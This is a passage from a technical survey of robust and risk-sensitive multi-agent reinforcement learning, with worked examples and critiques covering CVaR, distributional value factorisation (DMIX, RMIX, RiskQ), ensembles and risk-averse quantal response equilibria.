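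Their uncertainty set contains known groups of arrival patterns from past data and all mixtures of them. The worst mixture for the immediate reward is always a single group, because the expected reward of a mixture is the average of its groups' rewards. A separate network learns to predict which group gives the lowest reward for the current state and action. The algorithm simulates the step with that group and trains a VDN on the result. A solver then picks the best joint allocation that the available chutes allow, so these agents do not act separately, unlike those in Qu and colleagues' work.

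The small simulation had 10 chutes, 20 destinations and 9 groups.

| Training | Packages sent round again |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.16% |
| Robust, random group at each step | 1.56% |
| Robust, predicted worst group | 0.56% |
| Robust, exhaustive search for worst group | 0.55% |
| Separate policy for each group | 0.53% |

Prediction worked almost as well as exhaustive search and took under 300 seconds instead of at least 2,900. The last row comes close to measuring the loss in nominal performance, since each policy there specialises in the arrivals it is tested on. One robust policy for all nine groups came within 0.03 percentage points of these specialised policies.

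In a simulation with 187 chutes and 21 groups, robust training reduced the rate of repeat trips by 80% relative to ordinary training, while specialised policies reduced it by 85%. But the ordinary policy was trained on only one year of data and the robust one on several, so part of the 80% may come from training on more kinds of arrivals. The method also picks the group with the lowest immediate reward, which need not be the one that does the most damage over the day.

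Qu and colleagues trained GroupDR on the first five cities and kept New York for testing. In Tucson's later period, it scored far below ordinary training despite its broader training data. In New York, GroupDR with VDN did almost as well as TV and better than contamination. Its scores varied little with the severity of the climate shift, which Qu and colleagues think is because it relies on worst-case rewards from the environments seen in training. Their version sampled episodes from the five cities at random, whereas Liu and colleagues simulate each step in the predicted worst group. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the original method, which also had representative historical data for the conditions it would face.

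### Better performance in the training environment

Qu and colleagues also report that robust training does not always reduce nominal performance, and in several cases improved it. In single-agent robust learning, by contrast, caution often lowers the return in the training environment. They attribute the difference to robustness offsetting the errors from each agent seeing only part of the state and acting separately.

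The evidence is a bar chart of scores in Tucson on days 1 to 200, without tabulated values. The closest tabulated scores are for Tucson in the later period, which is a mild shift and therefore not nominal. There, TV gained 0.021 with VDN, 0.021 with QMIX and 0.045 with QTRAN. Contamination gained 0.016 with QMIX and 0.009 with QTRAN, but lost 0.008 with VDN. Most of these differences are within the noise of five runs.

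If the robust team scores higher than the ordinary team in the training environment, the ordinary team was not at its best, as with COMA in the ERNIE experiments. For contamination, the finding means that ordinary training in Tucson sometimes works better with a smaller discount factor. This is plausible even without partial observation, because a smaller discount factor makes the targets depend less on the network's inaccurate estimates.

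The training schedule may also have weakened the baseline. Training lasted 600 episodes of 288 steps, or 172,800 steps, and the target network changed every 25,000 steps. If both counts refer to steps in the simulator, it changed only six times. Each change extends the value estimates by about one future step, so even the ordinary team may have learned to look only about half an hour ahead. Longer training, with the discount tuned separately for each method, would show whether the advantage lasts.

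### StarCraft with noisy positions

The last experiment used a StarCraft map on which three ranged units face five melee units. The test added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 to each agent's observation of every enemy's normalised position. Qu and colleagues tested only contamination. They used VDN and QMIX but left out QTRAN because it is known to do poorly in StarCraft. A fail state worth zero suits this game because a defeated team earns no further reward.

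Small values of the radius $\rho$ significantly raised the win rate under noise, averaged over five runs. As $\rho$ increased, the improvement first grew and then shrank. According to the paper, a small radius prepares the team for the shift, while a large one makes it too conservative.

A simpler explanation for the same curve is that increasing $\rho$ lowers the discount factor, and the best discount for a task usually gives a horizon that is neither very short nor very long. A team with too short a horizon gives up moves that help later in the battle, such as retreating to shoot from a distance, with or without sensor noise. Plotting the win rate without noise against $\rho$ would help separate the two explanations. If it rose and fell in the same way, the gain under noise would mostly reflect better training.

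## Learning the distribution of returns and the uncertainty of value estimates

Distributional value learning estimates the distribution of the return, $Z(s,a)$, from ordinary experience in the simulator, without the uncertainty set that someone has to choose in advance for worst-case training. With this distribution, agents can tell a safe action from a gamble with the same mean return. To make them prefer the safe action, the algorithm applies a risk measure, which turns the distribution into one number and gives bad outcomes extra weight.

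### How a network learns a distribution

Most team methods describe the distribution by its quantiles. The quantile $\theta(\omega)$ is the smallest value $x$ such that the return is at most $x$ with probability at least $\omega$, so $\theta(0.5)$ is the median. Averaging the quantiles over all levels $\omega$ gives the mean.

The simplest networks output $K$ quantiles for each action, at the fixed levels $(k-\frac12)/K$. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a network to plan inspections in space. An implicit quantile network instead takes the level $\omega$ as an input, so it can estimate any quantile.

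Training relies on a distributional version of the Q-learning update:

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} r + \gamma Z(s',a')$$

The $D$ means that the two sides have the same distribution, and $a'$ is the action the agent would choose next. The algorithm draws a level $\omega'$ for the next state and a level $\omega$ for the current one, and computes the error

$$\delta = r + \gamma\,\theta(s',a',\omega') - \theta(s,a,\omega)$$

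The quantile loss is $|\omega - \mathbb{1}\{\delta<0\}|\cdot|\delta|$, where $\omega$ is the quantile level and $\delta$ is the target minus the estimate. At $\omega = 0.1$, a target below the estimate has weight 0.9 and a target above it has weight 0.1. The average loss is therefore smallest when 10% of the targets lie below the estimate, which makes the estimate the 0.1 quantile. Implementations usually replace $|\delta|$ with a function that is quadratic near zero, so that the gradient does not jump there.

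*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that with an implicit quantile network, a user can adjust the attitude to risk at decision time by changing which quantile levels to sample. However, the learned distribution is still based on the assumption that later actions follow the rule used in training.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

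$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha \theta(\omega)\,d\omega$$

Suppose joint action A returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, while B always returns 6. A has a mean of 7, so a team that maximises mean return picks A. The worst 20% of A's outcomes are half losses of 20 and half gains of 10, so its CVaR at 20% is −5. B's is 6, so a risk-averse team picks B and gives up 1 in mean return.

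| Level $\alpha$ | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 7 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.2 | −5 | 6 |
| 0.1 | −20 | 6 |

A related measure, value at risk, is the quantile $\theta(\alpha)$. At the 20% level, A's value at risk is 10 because the loss has a probability below 20%, so an agent using this measure would choose A. Networks with few quantiles can also miss rare losses. With four quantiles, the lowest level is 0.125, and a perfectly trained network would estimate that A always returns 10.

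### Risk aversion as a worst case

CVaR is also the worst mean that an adversary can cause by making outcomes more likely, if it may multiply each probability by at most $1/\alpha$. Let $p$ be the original distribution and $q$ any distribution with $q(x) \le p(x)/\alpha$ for every outcome $x$. Then for any number $\nu$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[X] \;\ge\; \nu - \mathbb{E}_q[\max(\nu - X, 0)] \;\ge\; \nu - \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_p[\max(\nu - X, 0)]$$

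The first step drops the outcomes above $\nu$, and the second uses the limit on $q$. If $\nu$ is the $\alpha$-quantile, the right-hand side equals CVaR. The adversary reaches this bound by giving the worst outcomes as much probability as it can until none is left. This gives the dual form:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{q \,\le\, p/\alpha}\mathbb{E}_q[X]$$

In the example, $\alpha = 0.2$ lets the adversary multiply probabilities by up to five. The adversary raises the chance of losing 20 from 10% to 50%, which lowers A's mean to −5. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) describes the same link to robust decision-making for a wider class of risk measures.

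*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) showed that in a Markov decision process, minimising the CVaR of total cost is equivalent to minimising expected cost under the worst modelling errors within a fixed budget. The budget covers the whole episode, so at a CVaR level of $\alpha = 0.2$, the errors can make no complete sequence of events more than five times as likely as it is under the original model.

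Applying CVaR separately at every step gives the adversary a new budget each time. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), this is essentially an $(s,a)$-rectangular robust problem, which is easy to solve step by step. It is also far more pessimistic, because over ten steps at $\alpha = 0.2$ the adversary can make a sequence $5^{10}$ (nearly ten million) times as likely.

A single budget for the episode is harder to optimise. One approach tracks how much of the budget remains and updates the risk level after every step. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) shows that this approach can correctly evaluate a given policy, but can overestimate the true CVaR when used to search for the best policy. The second finding contradicts earlier proofs, including one by Chow and colleagues.

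### Which changes the dual form covers

Risk-averse learning protects against a changed environment if the change makes known bad outcomes more frequent by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$. If A's chance of failure doubles to 20% after deployment, its mean falls to 4 and B becomes the better choice. The risk-averse team has already chosen B without training in the changed environment.

CVaR gives no protection against outcomes that never occur in training. B always returned 6 in the simulator, so its CVaR there is 6 for every choice of $\alpha$. If a worn motor makes B fail 30% of the time, with a return of −20, its mean return drops to −1.8. The total-variation (TV) adversary described earlier can introduce such failures.

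If neither the simulator nor the policies are random, every return distribution is a single point, so risk-averse training is the same as ordinary training. A designer who wants protection against heavier loads must therefore vary the load during training, so that the return distribution reflects this variation.

### Splitting a distribution among agents

In a team, each agent must still be able to choose its action alone. *DFAC Framework* (2021) introduced a way to combine distributional learning with value factorisation. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2023) extended that work in *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

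Replacing the individual values in QMIX with distributions does not work, because a mixing network can change which action has the higher mean. Suppose one action always has value 2 and another has value 0 or 3 with equal probability, so their means are 2 and 1.5. After an exponential transformation, which never reverses the order of two numbers, the means are 7.39 and 10.54, and the second action looks better.

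DFAC therefore treats the mean and the spread separately. Its version of QMIX, called DMIX, uses

$$Z_{tot} = M(Q_1,\dots,Q_N \mid s) + \sum_i (Z_i - Q_i)$$

where $M$ is the QMIX mixing network and $Q_i$ is the mean of $Z_i$. The sum has mean zero, so the individually greedy actions still maximise the team's mean. To add the distributions cheaply, DMIX adds their quantiles at the same level $\omega$. This amounts to assuming that all the agents have good or bad luck together. Two independent quantities with a standard deviation of 1 have a sum with a standard deviation of 1.41, but adding their quantiles gives up to 2. Sun and colleagues accept this error because they use the distribution mainly to help the network learn better internal features.

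The table shows the median percentage of StarCraft battles won over five training runs. DDN is the distributional version of VDN.

| Battle | VDN | DDN | QMIX | DMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 0.0 | 83.9 | 12.8 | 49.4 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 67.2 | 91.1 |
| 10 mixed infantry against 12 | 89.2 | 97.2 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 63.1 | 91.5 | 84.8 | 85.5 |
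| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings | 85.3 | 95.4 | 37.6 | 90.5 |

The gains are large, and the baselines' network sizes were tuned too. DMIX beat QMIX on four of six harder maps. But all these battles took place under training conditions, and both distributional methods choose actions by their mean returns, so the results are evidence of better nominal performance but not of robustness.

### Risk-averse agents in RMIX

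*RMIX* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) makes agents averse to risk by giving each one its own return distribution and having it choose the action with the highest CVaR. A QMIX mixing network then combines the individual CVaR values into a team value. Another network sets each agent's risk level at every step by comparing its current return distribution with its history.

Agents receive only a team reward, so RMIX has to invent individual rewards for learning the distributions. It uses each agent's CVaR as a substitute, with the target

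$$C_i(h_i,a_i) + \gamma Z_i(h_i',a_i')$$

where $C_i$ is the CVaR. This counts the future twice, because $C_i$ already summarises the whole future return. Without randomness, $C_i$ equals $Z_i$, and the two sides can agree only if the next value is zero. The learned distributions are therefore not really distributions of return, and the dual form gives no guarantee for them.

RMIX learned faster or won more often than its baselines on six StarCraft maps, again when tested under its training conditions. In one recorded battle, the risk level was low while a lone agent lured enemies through a corridor, and rose to 1 (no risk aversion) once the team was clearly winning. RMIX also worked well with fixed risk levels in an ablation on two maps, but it learned more slowly.

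Caution may have helped by reducing overestimation, a benefit unrelated to risk. Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it takes a maximum over noisy estimates, and Qiu and colleagues prove that lowering $\alpha$ reduces this bias. They also acknowledge that their mixed value is not the team's CVaR.

### Why individual risks do not add up

Suppose two robots each take a gamble like A, which pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Their failures are independent, and the team's payoff is the sum of theirs. At the 10% level, each robot's CVaR is −20, so the two CVaRs sum to −40. But the robots fail together only 1% of the time. In the worst 10% of cases, the team usually loses 10, and its CVaR is −13.

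This difference can lead to a bad decision. If each robot has a safe option that always returns −10, it prefers that option to the gamble, whose CVaR is −20. The team then gets −20 in total, whereas its CVaR would be −13 if both robots gambled.

Shen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *RiskQ*, formulated the condition that a risk-averse team needs. It is the greedy-action condition, IGM, with a risk measure $\psi_\alpha$ in place of the mean:

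$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} \psi_\alpha[Z_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})] = \left(\arg\max_{a^1}\psi_\alpha[Z_1(h^1,a^1)],\dots,\arg\max_{a^N}\psi_\alpha[Z_N(h^N,a^N)]\right)$$

They call this condition RIGM, for risk-sensitive individual-global-max. When the risk measure is the mean, RIGM is the same condition that DMIX meets, but DMIX does not meet RIGM for value at risk. *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another method, DRIMA, as separating environmental risk from the risk due to teammates. DRIMA does not meet RIGM for CVaR.

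RiskQ meets the condition by building each team quantile from the agents' quantiles at the same level:

$$\theta_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a},\omega) = \sum_i k_i\,\theta_i(h^i,a^i,\omega), \qquad k_i \ge 0$$

CVaR is a weighted average of quantiles, so the team's CVaR becomes $\sum_i k_i\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_i)$, and each agent can maximise its own term. The same argument applies to value at risk and any other measure that averages quantiles with fixed weights. The argument holds only if the $k_i$ are the same for all actions and all levels $\omega$.

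Individual risks do add up when the agents' luck is perfectly linked, and RiskQ models every team return this way. But this structure cannot represent the two robots' payoffs exactly. At the 5% level, the team's quantile is −10 if both gamble, −20 if both play safe and −30 if only one gambles. If these were sums of individual quantiles, the two cases where the robots act alike would have the same total as the two where they differ, but the totals are −30 and −60. So RIGM ensures that the agents agree with the learned team distribution, which may differ from the true one. Variants of RiskQ with fewer restrictions did worse in StarCraft, so the restriction may matter little there.

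### Tests of RiskQ and later versions

RiskQ normally uses the Wang risk measure, which shifts weight smoothly towards bad outcomes. At the default setting, it treats a 10% chance of the worst outcome as about 30%. Action A would then score 1.1, and the team would pick B.

In a game where two agents must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff, RiskQ achieved the best possible return on both maps tested. In a driving game where speeding sometimes causes a crash, it learned to avoid all crashes sooner than the other methods did.

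In one StarCraft test, after training, Shen and colleagues made one of three allied units act at random half the time. Their method, RiskQ, won more often than the baselines, which included DMIX, RMIX and DRIMA. It also performed best on the same map without the random actions, so the comparison shows no loss of nominal performance.

The dual form does not explain this success. RiskQ's training target, like QMIX's, assumes that teammates act greedily, so random actions are almost absent from the learned distribution, and multiplying their probability by a constant has little effect. RiskQ also uses a different network from the methods it was compared with, so the result does not isolate the effect of risk aversion. In another experiment, switching about half of RiskQ's agents to a different risk measure greatly reduced performance, even when the new measure was the ordinary mean.

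Recent work builds on RiskQ's design. *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts RiskQ's condition to MAPPO, with state-dependent mixing weights. *MASK* (2026), designed for robots that share information over a wireless network, combines implicit quantile networks with a similar non-negative mixture. *Tackling Uncertainties in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Integration of Agent Termination Dynamics* (2025) also learns the team's return distribution, but chooses actions by the mean, as DMIX does.

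### When caution undermines cooperation

In a team, part of the variation in return comes from teammates who are still learning. Suppose cooperating returns 10 if a partner also cooperates and 0 otherwise, while working alone always returns 6. An agent that maximises expected return cooperates if its partner does so more than 60% of the time. An agent that maximises CVaR at 20% needs the partner to cooperate more than 92% of the time. If two such agents each see the other cooperate 90% of the time, both start working alone, and each gets 6 instead of 10.

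*The Price of Paranoia* (2026) finds that risk-averse objectives make cooperation collapse under a wider range of conditions. It proposes reducing the variance that an unpredictable partner adds to policy updates, without penalising variable returns. Agents can also be risk-averse about the other players' strategies, as in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026).

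### Distributions over rewards

Another use of distributions is to cope with noisy rewards during training. *Distributional Reward Estimation for Effective Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced DRE-MARL, in which each agent learns a normal distribution of the immediate reward for each of its actions. The value network then trains on the average reward over all the actions, weighted by the agent's policy. This average uses the observed reward for the action taken and the predicted mean for the others.

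Suppose an agent picks each of two actions half the time. It takes the first and receives a reward of 9 instead of the usual 5. The predicted reward for the second action is 3. The average of the two rewards is 6 instead of the usual 4, so averaging reduces the error from 4 to 2. An agent that almost always takes the same action gets little of this benefit.

Hu and colleagues compared DRE-MARL with other methods under both exact and noisy rewards. The table shows scores for the task in which agents must spread out over several landmarks. "Single estimate" predicts one number for each reward instead of a distribution.

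| Method | 3 agents, exact | 3 agents, noisy | 7 agents, exact | 7 agents, noisy | 10 agents, exact | 10 agents, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRE-MARL | −154 | −161 | −3,070 | −3,200 | −8,138 | −8,605 |
| Single estimate | −167 | −186 | −3,101 | −3,262 | −8,418 | −8,792 |
| MADDPG | −169 | −213 | −3,428 | −3,617 | −8,938 | −9,365 |
| MAPPO | −425 | −773 | −5,674 | −7,481 | −13,375 | −19,696 |

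DRE-MARL has the best score in every column. Across all nine tasks, it came first in five with exact rewards and five with noisy rewards.

However, the noise formula also multiplies the average reward by 1.05. If the scores include this change, they fall by 5% even when behaviour stays the same. DRE-MARL's scores fell by 4% to 6%, so the noise seems to have had almost no effect on its policies. The same is true of MADDPG and the single estimate with seven or ten agents. DRE-MARL clearly withstands the noise better than these two only with three agents. In the larger teams, it already led when the rewards were exact.

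A third setting adds each action's index number to the reward, with almost no randomness. This mostly changes the task, because agents earn more by choosing higher-numbered actions. The scores therefore do not measure how much performance the noise removed. The method also works only with discrete actions and needs an assumption about the shape of the reward distribution.

### Estimating what the model does not know

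A return distribution describes randomness in the environment, called aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more experience can reduce it. Researchers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training an ensemble of value networks from different initial weights and measuring how much their estimates differ.

For example, three well-trained networks might all estimate the mean return of action A as 7, although A sometimes loses 20. For a rarely tried action C, they might estimate 9, 8 and 1. A pessimistic critic, which uses the lowest estimate, scores A at 7 and C at 1. It avoids C because C's value is uncertain, but it ignores the risk in A. CVaR would penalise A for its occasional loss, but it would miss the uncertainty about C if a single network had learned a wrong and overly narrow distribution for C.

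*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies agents that learn alone, treats the ensemble's estimates as an uncertainty set of possible values and generalises the rule of taking the lowest estimate. In a team, if every agent takes the lowest estimate from its own ensemble, the agents may rely on different networks. This is the same mistake as when agents prepare for different worst environments, which the DrIGM condition of Qu and colleagues is meant to prevent.

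Disagreement within an ensemble is also harder to interpret when agents learn in teams. *Ensemble-MIX* (2025) points out that it reflects both chance variation from the agents' random exploration and epistemic uncertainty from their unfamiliarity with one another. The method uses the disagreement to guide exploration and to weight the training of the value network, aiming to learn from fewer samples.

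Like CVaR, the disagreement within an ensemble does not measure the effect of a change in dynamics. If all the networks train in one simulator, they can agree closely on a value that is wrong for a heavier robot. Their disagreement is useful mainly when the change takes the team into situations that were rare in training.

More pessimism does not always bring more robustness. *UACER* (2025) trains one agent against an adversary and warns that pessimistic critics can reject valuable actions. In its tests on two simulated robots, robustness improved as the ensemble grew to about five networks, but larger ensembles did not improve it further. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) adjusts the adversary's strength to the risk the agent faces in each state, so the agent still experiences enough good behaviour to learn from.

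Pessimism matters most when a team learns from a fixed dataset and cannot test its estimates. *Meta-Offline and Distributional Multi-Agent RL for Risk-Aware Decision-Making* (2025) combines CVaR with conservative Q-learning, which adds to the loss a multiple of

$$\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(o,a') - Q(o,a)$$

where $a$ is the action recorded in the data. If the recorded action has value 5 and an untried one has value 8, this term is 3.05. Lowering the untried action's value to 4 reduces it to 0.31. The penalty thus keeps agents from choosing actions merely because nobody has tried them, while CVaR handles the variation in the returns that the data do contain.

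## Equilibria for agents that avoid risk and respond imperfectly

An agent in a team faces uncertainty from both the environment and the other agents. Distributional value learning usually combines the two in a single return distribution. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024) treat them separately in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, so an agent can be cautious specifically about what the others will do. In their model, no agent reliably picks its best action. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) build a learning algorithm on the resulting equilibrium in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, and argue that this equilibrium is more stable than a Nash equilibrium.

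### Quantal response

A quantal response gives better actions higher probabilities but never rules any action out. The most common form is the logit response, a softmax of the expected payoffs:

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \exp\big(\epsilon\, u_i(a)\big)$$

where $u_i(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ and $\epsilon$ is the agent's precision. If two actions are worth 3.6 and 2, an agent with precision 1 takes the better one 83% of the time. At precision 0.1 this falls to 54%, and at precision 10 the agent almost never errs.

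In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every agent responds in this way to the others' actual probabilities. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995. With logit responses, QREs are the equilibria of the entropy-regularised games described earlier, where the entropy bonus is $H(\pi_i)/\epsilon$.

### Caution about a partner

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose stag or hare. Each gets 4 if both choose stag, but a hunter who chooses stag alone gets nothing. A hunter who chooses hare always gets 2. If the partner chooses stag with probability 0.9, choosing stag yields 3.6 on average, so it is the better choice.

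A cautious hunter can value each action by its entropic risk instead of its mean:

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\tau u}\big]$$

Here $u$ is the payoff and $\tau$ is the hunter's aversion to risk. The value approaches the mean payoff as $\tau$ approaches zero, and the worst payoff as $\tau$ grows. At $\tau = 1$, stag is worth $-\log(0.9e^{-4} + 0.1) = 2.15$, so the hunter still chooses it. At $\tau = 2$, stag is worth 1.15, so the hunter chooses hare.

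Like CVaR, entropic risk has a dual form with an adversary. The adversary can change the partner's probabilities, but doing so adds a penalty to the expected payoff, equal to $1/\tau$ times the KL divergence from the real probabilities. At $\tau = 1$, the adversary makes the partner hunt hare 86% of the time. This cuts the expected payoff of stag to 0.57, and adding the penalty of 1.58 gives the entropic value of 2.15.

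A hunter choosing between the two actions takes stag only if the partner does so with probability above $1/(1+e^{-2\tau})$.

| Aversion $\tau$ | Value of stag | Partner reliability needed | Share of stag when hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.60 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.01 | 73% | 100% |
| 1 | 2.15 | 88% | 55% |
| 2 | 1.15 | 98% | 27% |

The last column applies the same risk measure differently. Mazumdar and colleagues define an action-dependent version, which values each action separately as above, and an aggregate version, which first averages the payoff over the agent's own random choice. In the aggregate version, a hunter who mixes stag and hare is assigned the average payoff of the two actions, weighted by how often it plays each, even when the partner does not hunt stag. Mixing therefore works as a hedge. At aversion 1, the best mixture is worth 2.51, more than either action alone.

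For any given policy, the action-dependent version is at least as pessimistic as the aggregate version, because its adversary can respond to each action separately. Mazumdar and colleagues nevertheless call the action-dependent version less conservative. Gonzales and colleagues use the aggregate version.

Doubling every payoff has the same effect on the choice as doubling the aversion, so a hunter with aversion 1 who picks stag would switch to hare if the payoffs doubled to 8 and 4.

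### Combining the two

In a risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium (RQRE), each agent $i$ chooses the policy $\pi_i$ that maximises

$$\min_{p}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim p}\big[u_i(\pi_i, a_{-i})\big] + \frac{1}{\tau_i}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{-i})\Big\} + \frac{1}{\epsilon_i}H(\pi_i)$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ is the others' actual behaviour and $p$ is the adversary's version of it. Other penalties and regularisers can replace the KL divergence and the entropy. In a Markov game, another adversary can change the probabilities of the next state, again at a price.

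These equilibria are attractive mainly because they can be easier to compute than Nash equilibria. Mazumdar and colleagues give every player an imaginary adversary and have all players and adversaries learn by no-regret algorithms, which adjust play until no fixed alternative would have done much better on average. If the players are cautious and imprecise enough, their average strategies form an RQRE for any payoffs. For two players, the condition is $\tau_1\tau_2 \ge \epsilon_1\epsilon_2$.

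Mazumdar and colleagues derive this condition for a KL penalty with a log-barrier regulariser, and for a reversed KL penalty with entropy. The condition does not cover the KL penalty with entropy, which Gonzales and colleagues analyse in most detail. The proof fails there when an action's probability gets close to zero.

The condition still allows realistic behaviour. Mazumdar and colleagues found settings that satisfy it and reproduce people's average choices in 13 laboratory games to within 1%. They also tested two agents on a small grid beside a cliff, where moves become less reliable when the agents are close together. With more cautious settings, one agent took a longer route away from the cliff, while the other stayed out of the first agent's way and never reached its own goal. With less cautious settings, both reached their goals by riskier paths.

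### The learning algorithm

RQRE-OVI, the algorithm of Gonzales and colleagues, learns these equilibria when there are too many states to list. It assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the state and joint action. The "OVI" stands for optimistic value iteration. Each episode goes as follows:

1. Starting from the last step, the algorithm uses past data to fit a linear estimate of each agent's action values. The fitting target is the reward plus the risk-adjusted value of the next state.
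2. It adds a bonus for combinations of features that are rare in the data, and caps the result at $B$.
3. At each state it needs, it treats the estimated values as the payoffs of a matrix game and computes an approximate RQRE.
4. The agents play these equilibria for one episode, and the algorithm stores what happened.

As with the online methods described earlier, the theory measures progress by regret over $K$ episodes, but here the gain from deviating is in each agent's own risk-adjusted, regularised value. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms, regret is at most

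$$L B\sqrt{K d^3 H^3} + KH\big(e_{env} + L(e_{pol} + e_{eq})\big), \qquad B = H\Big(1 + \frac{\log|\mathcal{A}|}{\epsilon}\Big)$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions per agent, and the three $e$ terms are the errors in estimating environment risk, estimating risk from other agents, and solving the matrix games. The constant $L$ measures how much the environment's risk measure can amplify errors, and equals 1 for entropic risk.

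The first part of the bound shrinks per episode as training continues, but the second part does not, so any lasting error in the risk estimates or the solver leaves a permanent gap. Lower precision loosens the bound by raising $B$. With six actions, $B$ is $2.8H$ at precision 1 and $19H$ at precision 0.1.

The number of states does not appear in the bound, but the bound requires far more episodes than is practical. Regret per episode cannot exceed $B$, so the first part of the bound is informative only when $K$ exceeds $d^3H^3$. For the paper's Stag Hunt experiment, with 200 features and 75 steps, that is about $3\times10^{12}$ episodes, whereas the experiment used 5,000.

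Caution about the environment also takes many samples to learn. The error bound for estimating entropic risk from samples contains a factor of $e^{\tau B}$, because a rare bad outcome can dominate the average. With 75 steps and a risk aversion of 1, this factor is at least $10^{32}$.

As with other equilibria, low regret does not imply high nominal performance. In a stag hunt, two hunters who always take hare have almost nothing to gain by deviating alone, though both would earn more if they hunted stag together.

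### Small payoff errors and a coordination game

The algorithm computes its equilibria from estimated payoffs, so it matters how far an estimation error can move them. Gonzales and colleagues state that for any two sets of payoffs $Q$ and $\tilde Q$, the corresponding RQREs satisfy

$$\|\pi(Q) - \pi(\tilde Q)\|_1 \le \frac{c}{\mu}\,\|Q-\tilde Q\|_\infty, \qquad \mu = \frac1\epsilon + \tau^2$$

for some constant $c$ when the risk measure is entropic and the regulariser is entropy. Small errors should therefore cause small changes in behaviour, especially when agents are cautious and imprecise.

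They use a two-player game to show that a Nash equilibrium lacks this property. Each player chooses action 1 or 2. Both get 1 if they both choose action 1, $\alpha$ if they both choose action 2, and 0 if their choices differ. A rule that selects the Nash equilibrium with the higher payoff picks action 1 at $\alpha = 0.99$ and action 2 at $\alpha = 1.01$. This change of 0.02 in $\alpha$ switches both players' actions, as would an even smaller change around $\alpha = 1$.

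With logit responses at precision 1 and no risk aversion, the probability of action 1 moves only from 50.25% to 49.75%.

The paper attributes the jump to the existence of several Nash equilibria, not to the selection rule. In this game, though, both players choosing action 1 is a Nash equilibrium for every positive $\alpha$, so a rule that always selected it would avoid the jump.

The stability result also needs a stronger condition than the paper states. It assumes that each agent has a single best response to the others, but a game can still have several equilibria under that assumption. At $\alpha = 1$ without risk aversion, the game has one QRE up to precision 2 and three above it. At precision 4, the players choose action 1 with probability 2%, 50% or 98%, depending on the equilibrium, so a small error could again move the algorithm from one equilibrium to another. Entropic aversion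 of 2 raises the threshold to about 5 but does not remove it.

Making the equilibrium unique lowers the players' payoffs here. At $\alpha = 1$ the two actions are interchangeable, so a unique equilibrium must give each a probability of 50%. The players then match only half the time and earn 0.5 each, whereas they would each earn 1 under either of the two competing stable conventions.

*Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) gives a more careful result for two players. It adds the imaginary adversaries to the game and requires the enlarged game to be strongly monotone, which roughly means that the penalties outweigh the feedback between players. The equilibrium is then unique, and the change in behaviour is at most a constant times the change in payoffs. The condition depends only on the penalties, so a designer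 can check it before knowing the game.

They extend this to a Q-learning method for games without a fixed length, but the conditions are very restrictive. One assumption requires the risk penalty to be strongly convex and to obey the triangle inequality, but no distance has both properties. Limiting how fast the penalty changes with the opponent's policy would be enough for the proof. Even then, with two actions per player, the discount factor could be at most 0.2, so the agents would barely look beyond the next step.

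### Strategic robustness by optimal transport

*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) also has agents prepare for deviations by the others, but it limits the size of those deviations instead of penalising them. Each agent maximises its worst-case payoff over all opponent behaviour within a given Wasserstein distance of the actual behaviour. According to Gonzales and colleagues, these strategically robust equilibria exist under the same assumptions as Nash equilibria. As the distance grows from zero, they range from Nash equilibria to equilibria in which each agent assumes the worst of everyone else.

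Suppose stag and hare are a distance of 1 apart. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can lower the partner's probability of hunting stag from 0.9 to 0.8, which makes stag worth 3.2. The hunter prefers stag up to a radius of 0.4. Doubling all the payoffs does not change this choice, but it can change the choice of a hunter who uses entropic risk.

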